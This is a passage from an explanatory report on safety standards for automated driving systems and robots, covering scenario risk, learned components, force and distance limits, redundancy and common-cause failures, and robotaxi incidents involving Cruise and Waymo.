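Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) explain in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic* that estimating how often a triggering condition will cause harm takes more than multiplying two averages. Suppose the shuttle faces a low sun for 2 per cent of its driving time and has pedestrians crossing ahead for 5 per cent. If the two were independent, they would coincide for 0.1 per cent of the driving time. But if the low sun comes during the walk to school, when pedestrians are crossing for 20 per cent of the time, they coincide for 0.4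 per cent. The standard requires engineers to account for such dependence if they use exposure to argue for lower risk.

### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas, according to whether engineers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

At first, nobody knows that the shuttle misses pedestrians in low sun, so the scenario is in area 3. When the engineers discover the problem, the scenario moves to area 2. If they add a radar and the shuttle then brakes reliably, the scenario moves to area 1. The aim is to shrink areas 2 and 3 until the remaining risk is acceptable, and the standard doesn't require either to be empty.

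Engineers cannot show that area 3, the set of unknown hazardous scenarios, is empty. They would need a list of every scenario the shuttle might meet, but they can list only the scenarios they already know. Even a complete list would go out of date when a new kind of scooter appeared or a software update changed how the shuttle behaved. ISO 21448 instead requires evidence, with sufficient confidence, that the residual risk from these scenarios meets the acceptance criteria.

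Reichenbächer and colleagues note that the areas represent numbers of scenarios rather than amounts of risk. If one hazardous scenario occurs once in 100,000 miles and 1,000 others each occur once in a billion miles, eliminating those 1,000 would make the hazardous areas look almost empty but leave about 91 per cent of the dangerous encounters. Developers therefore have to estimate how often scenarios occur and how much harm they do. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating residual risk but provides no metric for the number of hazardous scenarios or their probability.

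*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) notes that neither ISO 21448 nor ISO 26262 defines "hazardous behaviour", though ISO 21448 uses the term often. One team might count every needless hard stop as hazardous, while another counts only those with a car close behind. They would then report different failure rates for identical vehicles. A developer can avoid this by stating a physical threshold, such as a rate of deceleration, in its acceptance criterion, as the 2021 draft allowed. An assessor still has to judge whether the threshold is sensible.

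Koopman and Widen object that ISO 21448 presumes a developer can write a sufficiently complete specification before release. Field monitoring partly answers this objection by letting developers correct the specification later, but they discover some omissions only after those omissions have put people at risk. Koopman and Widen also want safety standards to require a driverless car to enforce the limits of its own operational design domain (ODD), since no driver is there to decide that the snow is too heavy.

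### Learned components

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers the training data as well as the trained model, because a neural network's behaviour depends largely on the examples it learned from. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a document that ISO can publish with less consensus than a full standard requires.

Developers begin by turning the vehicle's safety requirements into requirements for the AI system. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), they should draw on safety analyses, insufficiencies discovered during operation, and a definition of the input space. For a pedestrian detector, the input space might include people of every height, standing or in wheelchairs, up to 80 metres away, by day and night.

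The dataset has its own life cycle. Engineers analyse how flaws in the data could lead to harm, write requirements for the dataset, and then design and build it. They verify and validate it before use, then maintain it. If only 200 of a million training images show somebody in a wheelchair, the analysis of data flaws should expose the shortage. A single accuracy figure could hide it, because the network could miss all 200 and still be right on 99.98 per cent of the images.

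A network that does well on familiar images may do badly when conditions change, for instance after heavy snow or when the car moves to another city. To address this, ISO/PAS 8800 has developers define the conditions the network must handle and test it against them before release. After release, they collect field data, periodically re-evaluate the safety argument and retrain the network if necessary. They must validate and approve a retrained network again, because training that improves its performance in snow could make it worse at recognising cyclists.

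ISO explains that it cannot set detailed requirements because the uses of AI vary too widely and the technology changes too quickly. Instead, each project needs its own argument that its AI components are safe. This lets developers use new methods, but two companies could follow the same document and offer very different evidence.

The document also leaves hazard analysis to the vehicle-level standards. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises it for assuming that developers have already translated the vehicle's acceptance criterion into error rates for the AI component, which they have not done for Level 3 systems. The translation is hard because a network's mistakes tend to cluster. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 1 per cent of images. If the misses were independent, the chance of ten in a row would be 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. But a detector that misses someone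 because of an unusual coat may miss that person in all ten images. Engineers can't work out how often that will happen from the average error rate alone.

Sometimes a network cannot meet its requirements. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study on estimating a battery's remaining charge, notes that developers may then need to adjust the requirements. Relaxing a requirement is safe only if another change offsets the added risk. For example, developers could accept a shorter detection range at night if they also lowered the car's maximum speed.

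### Level 3 and Level 4 systems

ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), covers the whole ADS rather than one source of failure. This technical specification replaced a 2020 report and applies to Level 3 and Level 4 features. The developer describes the feature, sets risk acceptance criteria, derives safety requirements from them, and plans the design, verification, validation and in-service monitoring. An annex applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving. The developer gathers the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough for a stated use. Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan (2026), in *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083*, consider ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 insufficient for Levels 3 to 5 and recommend adding both ISO/TS 5083 and UL 4600, an American standard built around the safety case.

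ISO/TS 5083 also covers what the ADS needs from the people and organisations around it, such as training for users, instructions for first responders and the organisation of a robotaxi service. Koopman and Widen report that San Francisco's fire department eventually counted 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with emergency work. Some of the robotaxis had stopped because they could not handle a situation safely. ISO defines a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of an incident. However, a car that stops in front of a fire engine may protect its passengers while delaying help for someone else.

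The document's scope has large gaps. It exempts any ADS that was in operation or under development before publication in April 2025, so robotaxis already on the road then fall outside it unless their developers choose to follow it. It also doesn't cover safety during development, so it would not have applied to Uber's tests in Tempe. Betschinske and colleagues quote a draft suggesting that a Level 3 system needs about as much test driving as a current Level 2 system. They warn that calculating the distance for higher levels the same way as for Level 2 would produce an unachievable target.

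### Editions in late 2026

ISO is revising three of the four documents, including ISO 26262, whose third edition is in draft. The draft of *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, which covers supporting processes such as change management, went to a 12-week ballot on 14 October 2026. Its scope still excludes the "nominal performance" of electronic systems, so the division between faults and functional insufficiencies looks likely to remain. Part 3, which contains the hazard analysis, is titled "Product development at the item level" instead of "Concept phase" in *Road vehicles*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN. In *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), the safety company UL expected the third edition to be published in 2027.

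ISO began studying a working draft of the second edition of ISO 21448 on 3 July 2026, so the 2022 edition remains in force. ISO marked ISO/TS 5083 for revision in December 2025, eight months after publishing it. The current edition of ISO/PAS 8800 is from 2024.

### The articulated bus

Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that ran into the back of an articulated bus, a long bus with a flexible joint in the middle. The car's software detected both halves but tracked only the front one. A learned detector could cause a similar crash by failing to recognise this rare kind of vehicle. The table shows which standard would cover the mistake if engineers compared what happened with the specification.

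| Why the detector misses the bus | Standard |
|---|---|
| A memory fault corrupts the network's stored values | ISO 26262 |
| The specification called for images of articulated buses, but the team left them out | ISO 26262 |
| The specification never mentioned articulated buses | ISO 21448 |
| The network trained on enough images but still cannot recognise the buses reliably | ISO 21448 |

ISO/PAS 8800 covers the network in all four cases, but its guidance distinguishes malfunctions from functional insufficiencies. The wording of the specification can change which category a case falls into. If it said "detect every vehicle", every missed bus would violate it, and the last two cases would start to look like design errors. ISO acknowledges that one could interpret functional insufficiencies as systematic faults, but it keeps them separate because they need different remedies. A missing batch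 of images calls for a correction and better checks on the team's work, while an unreliable network may need another sensor or a narrower ODD.

This division is sensible as long as somebody takes responsibility for each case. But ISO 21448 assumes that engineers have dealt with faults under ISO 26262, which assumes that the intended functionality is safe. If the functional safety team treats a missing batch of images as a data problem, and the SOTIF team treats it as a software fault, neither may test for it. ISO/TS 5083 reduces this danger by requiring a safety case for the whole ADS, so an assessor can ask whether the car avoids buses without first deciding which team should have checked.

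An assessor also has to think of articulated buses. Before the crash, the developer could have moved this scenario from area 3 to area 2 by asking the local bus company what vehicles it runs. Other rare vehicles, such as a home-made parade float, don't appear on any operator's list, so developers have to rely on tests broad enough to include something like them.

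## How robot standards limit harm

Standards for industrial robots depend less on foreseeing every situation. They limit how close a moving robot may come to a person, how fast it may move and how hard it may press, so that a wrong movement does little harm. If an arm that packs boxes swings towards a worker but stops short of her or touches her only lightly, she is unhurt whether the cause was a bug, a broken sensor or a misread label.

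### Robots in factories

ISO revised both parts of ISO 10218 in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot as its manufacturer sells it. Part 2 covers the finished installation, including the tool on the end of the arm, the objects the robot handles, and any fences or sensors around it. According to the American standards institute ANSI, Part 1 now divides robots into two classes with different requirements for their safety functions, and includes a test for the maximum force of a Class I robot. BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the British edition of Part 2, sets a March 2027 deadline for European countries to withdraw conflicting national standards.

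The new edition absorbs requirements from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. A3's *ISO/TS 15066 Explained*, a summary from an automation trade body, lists its four techniques:

- the robot stands still while a person is in the shared space;
- a person guides the robot by hand;
- the robot monitors its distance from people and stops before it reaches them; or
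- the robot limits its power and force so that a collision does no harm.

Of the four collaborative techniques, only power and force limiting allows a moving robot to bump into somebody. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2024), the final draft of Part 2, keeps hand guiding, speed and separation monitoring, and power and force limiting as collaborative techniques, but lists the monitored standstill among its general safety functions.

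### Stopping before contact

A robot that relies on distance has to start stopping while the person is still some way off, because both of them keep moving until it comes to rest. Let the person walk at speed *v* and the robot approach at speed *u*. The robot takes time *r* to react and then time *s* to stop. If it brakes steadily, the simplified formula in *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* gives the separation distance as

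*S* = *v*(*r* + *s*) + *ur* + *us*/2 + *C* + *Z*

*C* is how far somebody can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects them, and *Z* is the uncertainty in the measured positions. COVR's *Maintain safe distance* (2021), a test protocol for robot arms, uses 0.2 metres for *C* and 0.05 metres for *Z* in its example. It assumes a walking speed of 1.6 m/s if the system cannot measure the person's speed safely. Suppose the robot moves at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and takes another 0.4 seconds to stop.

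| Contribution | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Person walks until the robot has stopped | 1.6 × 0.5 | 0.80 m |
| Robot moves before it brakes | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
| Robot moves while braking | 1.0 × 0.4 / 2 | 0.20 m |
| Reach and measurement error | 0.20 + 0.05 | 0.25 m |
| Total | | 1.35 m |

The robot must therefore begin to stop when the person is 1.35 metres away. At 2 m/s with the same brakes, it would take 0.8 seconds to stop and need a separation of 2.69 metres. At 0.25 m/s, 0.61 metres would be enough.

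A delay of a few hundredths of a second can make a robot fail a safety test. In COVR's example, the sensor detects people 1.85 metres from a reference point on the robot's path. In one test, the robot takes 0.49 seconds to react and stop, and passes the test by less than a centimetre. In the next test, it takes 0.53 seconds and fails, so the engineers would have to move the sensor or slow the robot. COVR recommends repeating each test ten times.

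The calculation also assumes that people are walking. ISO's *Safety of machinery -- Positioning of safeguards* (2010), the source of much of this method, does not cover running, jumping or falling. If somebody ran towards the robot in the table at 4 m/s, they would reach it 0.28 seconds after detection, while it was still moving at about 0.55 m/s.

### Contact that does not injure

Power and force limiting allows collisions but restricts how much they can hurt. According to *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022), ISO/TS 15066 sets limits at the onset of pain for 29 places on the body. Its pressure limits for clamping came from tests on 100 volunteers. Its limits for impacts and for blunt contact were estimated from the literature, and ISO regarded them as preliminary.

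Behrens and colleagues tested 112 healthy working-age people to replace those estimates. To imitate clamping, a machine pushed a small block or pad against the body at a millimetre a second until the volunteer pressed a switch to report slight pain. To imitate impacts, a weighted pendulum struck the same place repeatedly, a little faster each time, until the volunteer said stop. The volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones so they would not tense up beforehand. Doctors ruled out tests on the neck muscle, so its limit is estimated at 1.2 times the temple's.

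The researchers proposed these limits, among others, for blunt contact. Ten newtons (N) is roughly the weight of a kilogram.

| Place on the body | Clamping | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Temple | 60 N | 90 N |
| Abdomen | 60 N | 90 N |
| Thigh | 140 N | 200 N |
| Back of the hand | 150 N | 250 N |
| Pad of the forefinger | 150 N | 390 N |

Each limit is the 75th percentile of the pain thresholds, the same percentile ISO/TS 15066 uses for clamping, so three quarters of people would feel some pain at the limit. The limits still protect people because injury takes more force than pain. Behrens and colleagues cite early findings that bruising or swelling begins at about three times the force that first causes pain, although only one pilot study had examined this in several people. None of their volunteers was injured. They expect pain limits to make robots slow, and want the field to discuss whether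 standards should permit slightly more.

The older clamping limits may be too high. Behrens and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on a control group of 11 people and found much lower thresholds. For the abdomen, the 90th percentile was 49 N/cm², against 335 N/cm² in the earlier study. The earlier study also reported a force of only 36 N there, about a tenth of what 335 N/cm² would imply. The control group was small, but Park, Han and colleagues tested 90 Korean men and got results much closer to the newer figures (*Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, 2019).

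A tool held by a robot can make a permitted force dangerous, because pressure is force divided by area. Suppose a robot presses on the back of a trapped hand with 100 N, which is below the 150 N limit. A round pad 30 millimetres across would apply an average pressure of 14 N/cm². A screwdriver tip measuring 5 by 1 millimetres would apply 2,000 N/cm², nearly 12 times the limit of 170 N/cm² that Behrens and colleagues propose. The robot could press with no more than 8.5 N through that tip to stay within the proposed pressure limit.

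ISO/TS 15066 does not allow sharp shapes on the surface of a collaborative robot, but rounding the arm's edges does not help if its gripper holds a knife. Engineers therefore have to assess the tool and the load together with the arm. They can cover the blade or keep the robot away from people while it holds the knife.

### How often the protection may fail

These limits protect people only while the equipment enforcing them works. ISO 13849 covers *safety functions*, such as cutting a motor's power when somebody breaks a light beam. It grades each function by how often it fails dangerously, meaning in a way that would stop it from working when needed. *PL (Performance Level)*, a guide from the sensor manufacturer Keyence, lists five levels.

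| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |

The 2023 edition calls these figures average frequencies rather than probabilities. The German accident insurers' association DGUV says that only the name has changed.

Suppose the light beam's sensor fails dangerously 2 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour, the control logic 1 × 10⁻⁷ times and the switch that cuts the power 3 × 10⁻⁷ times. Any one of these failures disables the function, so the rates add up to 6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is level d. If 10,000 robots each run for 2,000 hours a year, about 12 of these functions will fail dangerously every year. A failure injures someone only if they enter the robot's path before anyone notices the fault. ISO's *Safety of machinery — Safety-related parts of control systems* (2026) gives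 a more precise way to calculate the rate, including for designs with two channels.

The calculation is possible because the function has few parts, their failure rates are known, and nobody disputes what it should do when the beam is broken. The calculation does not account for where the beam is mounted, so a beam too high to detect somebody crawling would still be level d.

A neural network that detects people is much harder to grade. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, used a depth camera and a neural network to locate a worker's body parts, so that a robot could slow down only as much as the nearest part required. The robot finished a screwdriving job more than 15 per cent faster than it did with a laser scanner. But one of the methods they tried could not detect people in certain poses. They tested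 the system with one person on one task and did not present it as certified or ready for use.

Level d allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. At ten images a second, a million hours is 36 billion images, while each of Bricher and Müller's accuracy measurements used about 1,000 samples. Because a network's misses tend to cluster, the developer would also have to show that long runs of misses are rare enough.

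### Service robots and crowds

ISO (2025) excludes places open to the public from Part 2 of ISO 10218. Robots in homes, shops and hotels come under ISO 13482, which excludes industrial and medical uses. Its 2014 edition was for "personal care robots". The second edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, covers both personal and commercial service robots and sets requirements for physical contact with people. In June 2026 it was a final draft awaiting formal approval, so the 2014 edition still applied.

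Force limits from factories do not transfer easily to the places where service robots work. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, a 2026 working draft of rules common to industrial and service robots, notes that service robots may be used with people of any age or ability. The proposed limits are based on the pain thresholds of healthy, working-age volunteers, which are a poor guide to those of a toddler or a frail 85-year-old.

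Keeping a safe distance is also difficult. In a crowd with two people per square metre, neighbours stand about 0.7 metres apart, measured centre to centre, so a robot that needed 1.35 metres of clear space could never move. It could creep forward and rely on gentle contact, but a push too soft to hurt might still make somebody fall, especially if the robot were heavy. The limits for pain do not cover falls. Stopping would not always be safe either, because people could trip over a robot that halted in a doorway.

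### Robots that fall over

Engineers can put a robot arm that is bolted to the floor into a safe state by cutting the power and letting the brakes hold it, so they can generally respond to any fault they detect by stopping the arm. One exception is an arm that stops while it is pressing somebody's hand against a table.

A robot that balances on two legs loses this option. Without power, its joints go slack or lock, and it falls. If a robot 1.7 metres tall toppled like a rigid pole, its head would hit the floor at about 7 m/s, more than five times the top speed of Behrens and colleagues' pendulum. The robot could crouch or sit down before switching off, but that needs working motors, sensors and software. The balance controller is therefore part of the safety function, and engineers would have to show that it very rarely fails, including after something else has broken. A car stays upright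 without its computer, although stopping in traffic can also be dangerous.

No current ISO standard covers the hazard posed by industrial robots that "could become unstable in the absence of power". According to the ISO members' proposal for one, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 does not apply to industry. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, will cover both robots with legs and those that balance on wheels. In June 2026 it was a committee draft, still open to comments from ISO's members. According to *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a company taking part, work began in July 2025 and should take three years.

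The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it would not cover a humanoid robot in a home. A second part, on installing these robots for particular jobs, is to follow.

### Robots that choose their own movements

Some developers train one neural network to control a robot across many jobs, turning camera images and spoken requests directly into movements. Nobody can list in advance everything such a robot will do. Limits on speed, distance and force can still reduce harm if a separate controller enforces them and the network cannot override it. For example, the controller would still limit the robot's speed if it reached for the wrong cup.

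COVR warns that any change to a robot's program requires new validation, which would be a heavy burden if the developer retrained the network every week. The burden is lighter for stopping distance if the protected area is fixed, because COVR then considers it enough to test at the highest speed with the heaviest load rather than testing every movement.

Fixed limits on speed and force work less well for contact, because a general-purpose robot may pick up a sponge and then a kitchen knife. If the limits are set for the sponge, the robot could stab somebody with the knife, but limits low enough to make the knife safe would leave the robot too weak for most work. Switching between limits requires the robot to recognise what it is holding, so safety again depends on a learned judgement. Such limits also don't prevent harm that involves little speed or force, such as tipping boiling water over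 a child or leaving a gas ring on.

### Why cars cannot work this way

A car has the same problem on a larger scale. At 30 mph (13.4 m/s), with half a second to react and braking at 7 m/s², it travels 19.5 metres before it stops. A pedestrian can walk 3.9 metres in that time. The robot formula would therefore require the car to start braking whenever anyone ahead was within about 23 metres, before adding a margin for its sensors. The car would hardly move on a street with people on the pavement.

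The car cannot make contact harmless either. In the simple model that Behrens and colleagues used to plan their impacts, force rises in proportion to speed and to the square root of the moving mass. Suppose a robot arm reaches the pain limit at 1 m/s. At 30 mph, even a vehicle as light as the arm would hit with about 13 times that force. Bruising begins at about three times the pain limit, so the vehicle would have to stay below about 3 m/s (7 mph) to avoid leaving a bruise. The model is crude at such speeds, but a real car is also far heavier than a robot arm, so the true safe speed would be lower. A delivery robot on a pavement might be able to travel that slowly, but a car in ordinary traffic cannot, so it has to avoid hitting people.

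## Fault tolerance and why it is never complete

A car cannot make a collision harmless, so its driving system has to keep it safe even after a part fails. This ability is called fault tolerance. For example, a car tolerates the loss of its front camera if it can still reach the roadside using radar and lidar. Robustness is the ability to cope with changed conditions while every part works, such as recognising pedestrians in fog. A car with two identical cameras could tolerate the loss of either one and still fail to recognise pedestrians in fog. Fault tolerance and robustness are properties of the car, whereas society's tolerance of risk is a judgement about how much harm to accept.

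### Spare channels and safe states

Engineers achieve fault tolerance mainly through redundancy, which means giving a system more than one channel that can do the same job. A channel might be a sensor and the software that interprets it. Diversity means making the channels different, for example by using a camera and a radar, so that they are less likely to fail for the same reason.

A fail-safe system responds to a fault by entering a state in which it can do no harm. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), describe a Swedish railway system that ran two separately written programs and turned the signals red if they disagreed. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control the slats and flaps on its wings, and disconnected the system if their outputs stayed too far apart. Neither system needed to determine which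 program was right, because the trains could stop and the crew had backup procedures for landing. A fail-operational system must keep working after a fault, for example by running three channels and following the majority.

A car needs some of both. If it cut its power at 30 mph, it might roll into a junction or stop in front of a lorry. So it has to keep sensing, steering and braking for the few seconds it takes to reach a minimal risk condition, or stable stop. It might stop in a parking space, on a hard shoulder or, if nothing better is available, in the lane it is already in. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that, despite the name, the risk in this state need not be the lowest possible.

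The backup has to work only until the car has pulled over, but it also has to be working when the main channel fails. Suppose each channel fails once in 10,000 hours on average and pulling over takes 10 seconds. The chance that a working backup fails in that time is about one in 3.6 million. But if the car checks its backup only every 100 hours, a failure goes unnoticed for 50 hours on average, so the chance that the backup has already failed when it is needed is about one in 200. Checking every hour would reduce this to about one in 20,000.

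Engineers cannot test every combination of faults. If a car has 1,000 parts that can each fail in one way, there are 499,500 possible pairs of faults and more than 166 million sets of three, and each may have different effects on wet and dry roads. Most combinations are too unlikely to matter if the faults are independent, but that may not be true if one fault makes another more likely.

### What a shared cause does to the arithmetic

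Take two channels that each miss an object once in 10,000 encounters, and a car that brakes if either channel detects something. If the misses are independent, the chance that both channels miss the same object is

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸

or one in 100 million. Now suppose that 5 per cent of each channel's misses come from a cause that affects both, such as mud across the whole front of the car. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The chance that both channels miss becomes

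0.05 × 10⁻⁴ + (0.95 × 10⁻⁴)² ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁶

or about 5 in a million, which is roughly 500 times worse. A fleet that encountered 10 million pedestrians a day would go from one joint miss every ten days to 50 a day.

Almost all of that risk comes from the shared cause, so improving the channels separately barely reduces it. If the mud also covers a third channel's sensor, adding that channel leaves the joint failure rate at about 5 in a million, rather than the one in a trillion expected if failures were independent. Reducing the shared portion from 5 per cent to 1 per cent would make the system about five times safer without making either channel more reliable.

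Shared causes also defeat well-made hardware. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. Still, hardware designers have a reason to expect some independence, since two bearings seldom wear out at the same time. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* notes that this expectation does not automatically carry over to software, where faults are design mistakes.

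### Twenty-seven programs

In N-version programming, separate teams write several programs from one specification, and the programs vote. Its promised reliability depends on the programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption with students at two universities, who wrote nine programs in Virginia and 18 in California. Each program had to read simulated radar reflections and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with one another. Before accepting a program, they ran it on 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not filter out the same mistakes from all of them.

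They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted program that had already been through several million tests. The students' programs were good; six never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1 per cent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Given their individual failure rates, about 127 would be expected if the programs failed independently. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, far too large to be chance. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

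Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not always with a computer's limited precision. When checking whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one programmer remembered the case where the angle between them is zero but forgot the one where it is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson did not think an unclear specification caused either mistake.

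The dependence varied greatly from one pair of programs to another, as three pairs from their data show.

| Programs | Total failures of each | Joint failures expected if independent | Joint failures observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 22 | 1,149 and 9,656 | 11 | 15 |
| 8 and 22 | 323 and 9,656 | 3 | 36 |
| 8 and 20 | 323 and 936 | 0.3 | 323 |

Program 20 failed on every input that program 8 failed on, so it would have been useless as a backup for program 8. Program 22 would have been a much better backup, even though it was the least reliable of all 27, because it gave the right answer on 287 of the 323 inputs that program 8 got wrong. A developer choosing between the two by average reliability alone would have picked program 20. A system that compared outputs might still have caught some joint failures, since two programs can give different wrong answers to the same input.

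Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misstating what it had done. The experiment does have clear limits, since the programs were short (327 to 1,004 lines) and all solved the same problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. However, the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. The researchers claimed only that voting may be less reliable than predicted by assuming that versions fail independently, and advised against relying on it in life-critical systems until there was more evidence.

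Cost used to discourage developers from writing several versions of a program. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are trying the method again now that language models can write programs cheaply. If one model writes all the versions, they may share the same mistake and fail together.

### Inputs that are hard for every version

Programmers who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes if some inputs are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) built a mathematical model around this idea. Let *θ*(*x*) be the chance that a newly written program fails on input *x*. The average of *θ* over all inputs is the overall failure rate, *p*. Two programs written separately both fail on input *x* with probability *θ*(*x*)², so their joint failure rate is the average of *θ*²:

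joint rate = *p*² + variance of *θ*

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, the programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if their programmers had no contact.

The same calculation applies to detecting pedestrians. Suppose each of two channels misses 5 per cent of people in dark clothing on unlit wet roads, who make up 0.2 per cent of encounters, and never misses anyone else. Each channel then misses one person in 10,000, and both miss the same person in 0.002 × 0.05², or 5 in a million, encounters. This is the same rate as in the mud example, but here nothing has broken and the two channels share no parts.

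Simply hiring a second team may not help much. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in the development environment would do little to reduce the faults that cause joint failures. Larger differences are more promising. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends the model to versions developed by different methods, so that each method has its own set of hard inputs. The joint rate is then

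*p*₁*p*₂ + covariance of *θ*₁ and *θ*₂

If inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the pair does better than it would if the two failed independently.

This is the best argument for combining different kinds of sensor. Low sun can blind a camera without affecting a radar, while a radar may fail to distinguish a person from the metal barrier behind them. If each sensor is weak in 0.2 per cent of encounters, as above, and both are weak in a tenth of those, they will both miss in about one in 2 million encounters. That is 50 times the rate expected if their misses were independent, but 200 times lower than the rate for either sensor alone.

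Even when sensors fail independently, the software that combines their data can introduce a shared failure. Uber's car in Tempe had lidar, radar and cameras, but they all fed the same tracking software, which discarded the pedestrian's tracking history whenever her classification changed. Two detectors trained on the same images may also miss the same unusual wheelchair. Engineers therefore have to look for shared causes of failure everywhere from the sensors to the brakes, including the power supply and the program that compares the channels.

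Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modeling software design diversity*, found clear evidence that diversity improves reliability, but no agreement on how much. Calculating the improvement requires knowing how dependent the channels are, which is hard to measure because pairs that rarely fail together take a very long time to test. If both channels fail together in one of every 100 million encounters, testers would need 100 million encounters to expect one joint failure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments therefore cannot justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical software needs. A developer can still use a cautious estimate of the dependence, as in the 5 per cent example, and claim only the smaller benefit.

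### When pulling over does the harm

Even a backup that works as designed can injure someone if it misjudges the situation. On the night of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi was crossing a junction in San Francisco. A pedestrian had walked across its lane against the signal and stopped in the next lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the robotaxi's path. Koopman reconstructs what followed from two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned.

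The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped 1.8 seconds after first touching her. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software was designed to either stay put or pull over, depending on the type of collision. The software misclassified this collision as a side impact and pulled over. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that Exponent, the engineering consultancy that analysed the crash, identified three errors. The car failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of it had hit her, and got its own location wrong.

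Several sensors picked up useful information, but most of it was hard to use because she was under the car. The car's body largely hid her from the lidar. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified or tracked them. The car finally stopped because her trapped body made a front wheel spin, and the software detected that the car was not moving properly, without identifying the cause. Otherwise, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

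The investigators identified no hardware or software failure, so this was a functional insufficiency in the safety response. Koopman thinks the car should have waited briefly for its remote assistance team before moving. Staff connected within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already pulling over. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have designed the car to clear the road quickly because the company had been heavily criticized for robotaxis that blocked traffic.

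Cruise estimated that its collision software could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. That is rare for one car, but Americans drive only about 74 million miles per road death, so the risk was not negligible. Cruise updated the software so that the car would have stayed where it was. California had already suspended Cruise's permits after a dispute over whether the company had told officials about the dragging.

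### The San Francisco power cut

Waiting for remote help is safer only if someone is free to answer. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars normally treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to cross. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog. Fortune (2025) described cars that stopped in the middle of junctions, forcing other drivers to swerve around them.

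Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to California's transport regulator. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. Requests began to far exceed their usual number at about 5 pm, and the company suspended its service at 5.55 pm. Its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, some of which had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The car eventually drove on by itself in more than 96 per cent of the stops, and people had to retrieve it in the rest.

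A shared cause can make many cars in a fleet fail together, just as it can many parts of one car. If each of 829 cars had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of being stuck at a given moment, usually no more than one would be stuck. A power cut gives hundreds of cars the same problem at once, which also overloads the people who are supposed to help. Twenty assistants who each answered two requests a minute could keep up with 40 requests a minute, but if 400 cars asked for help at the same moment, the last would wait ten minutes.

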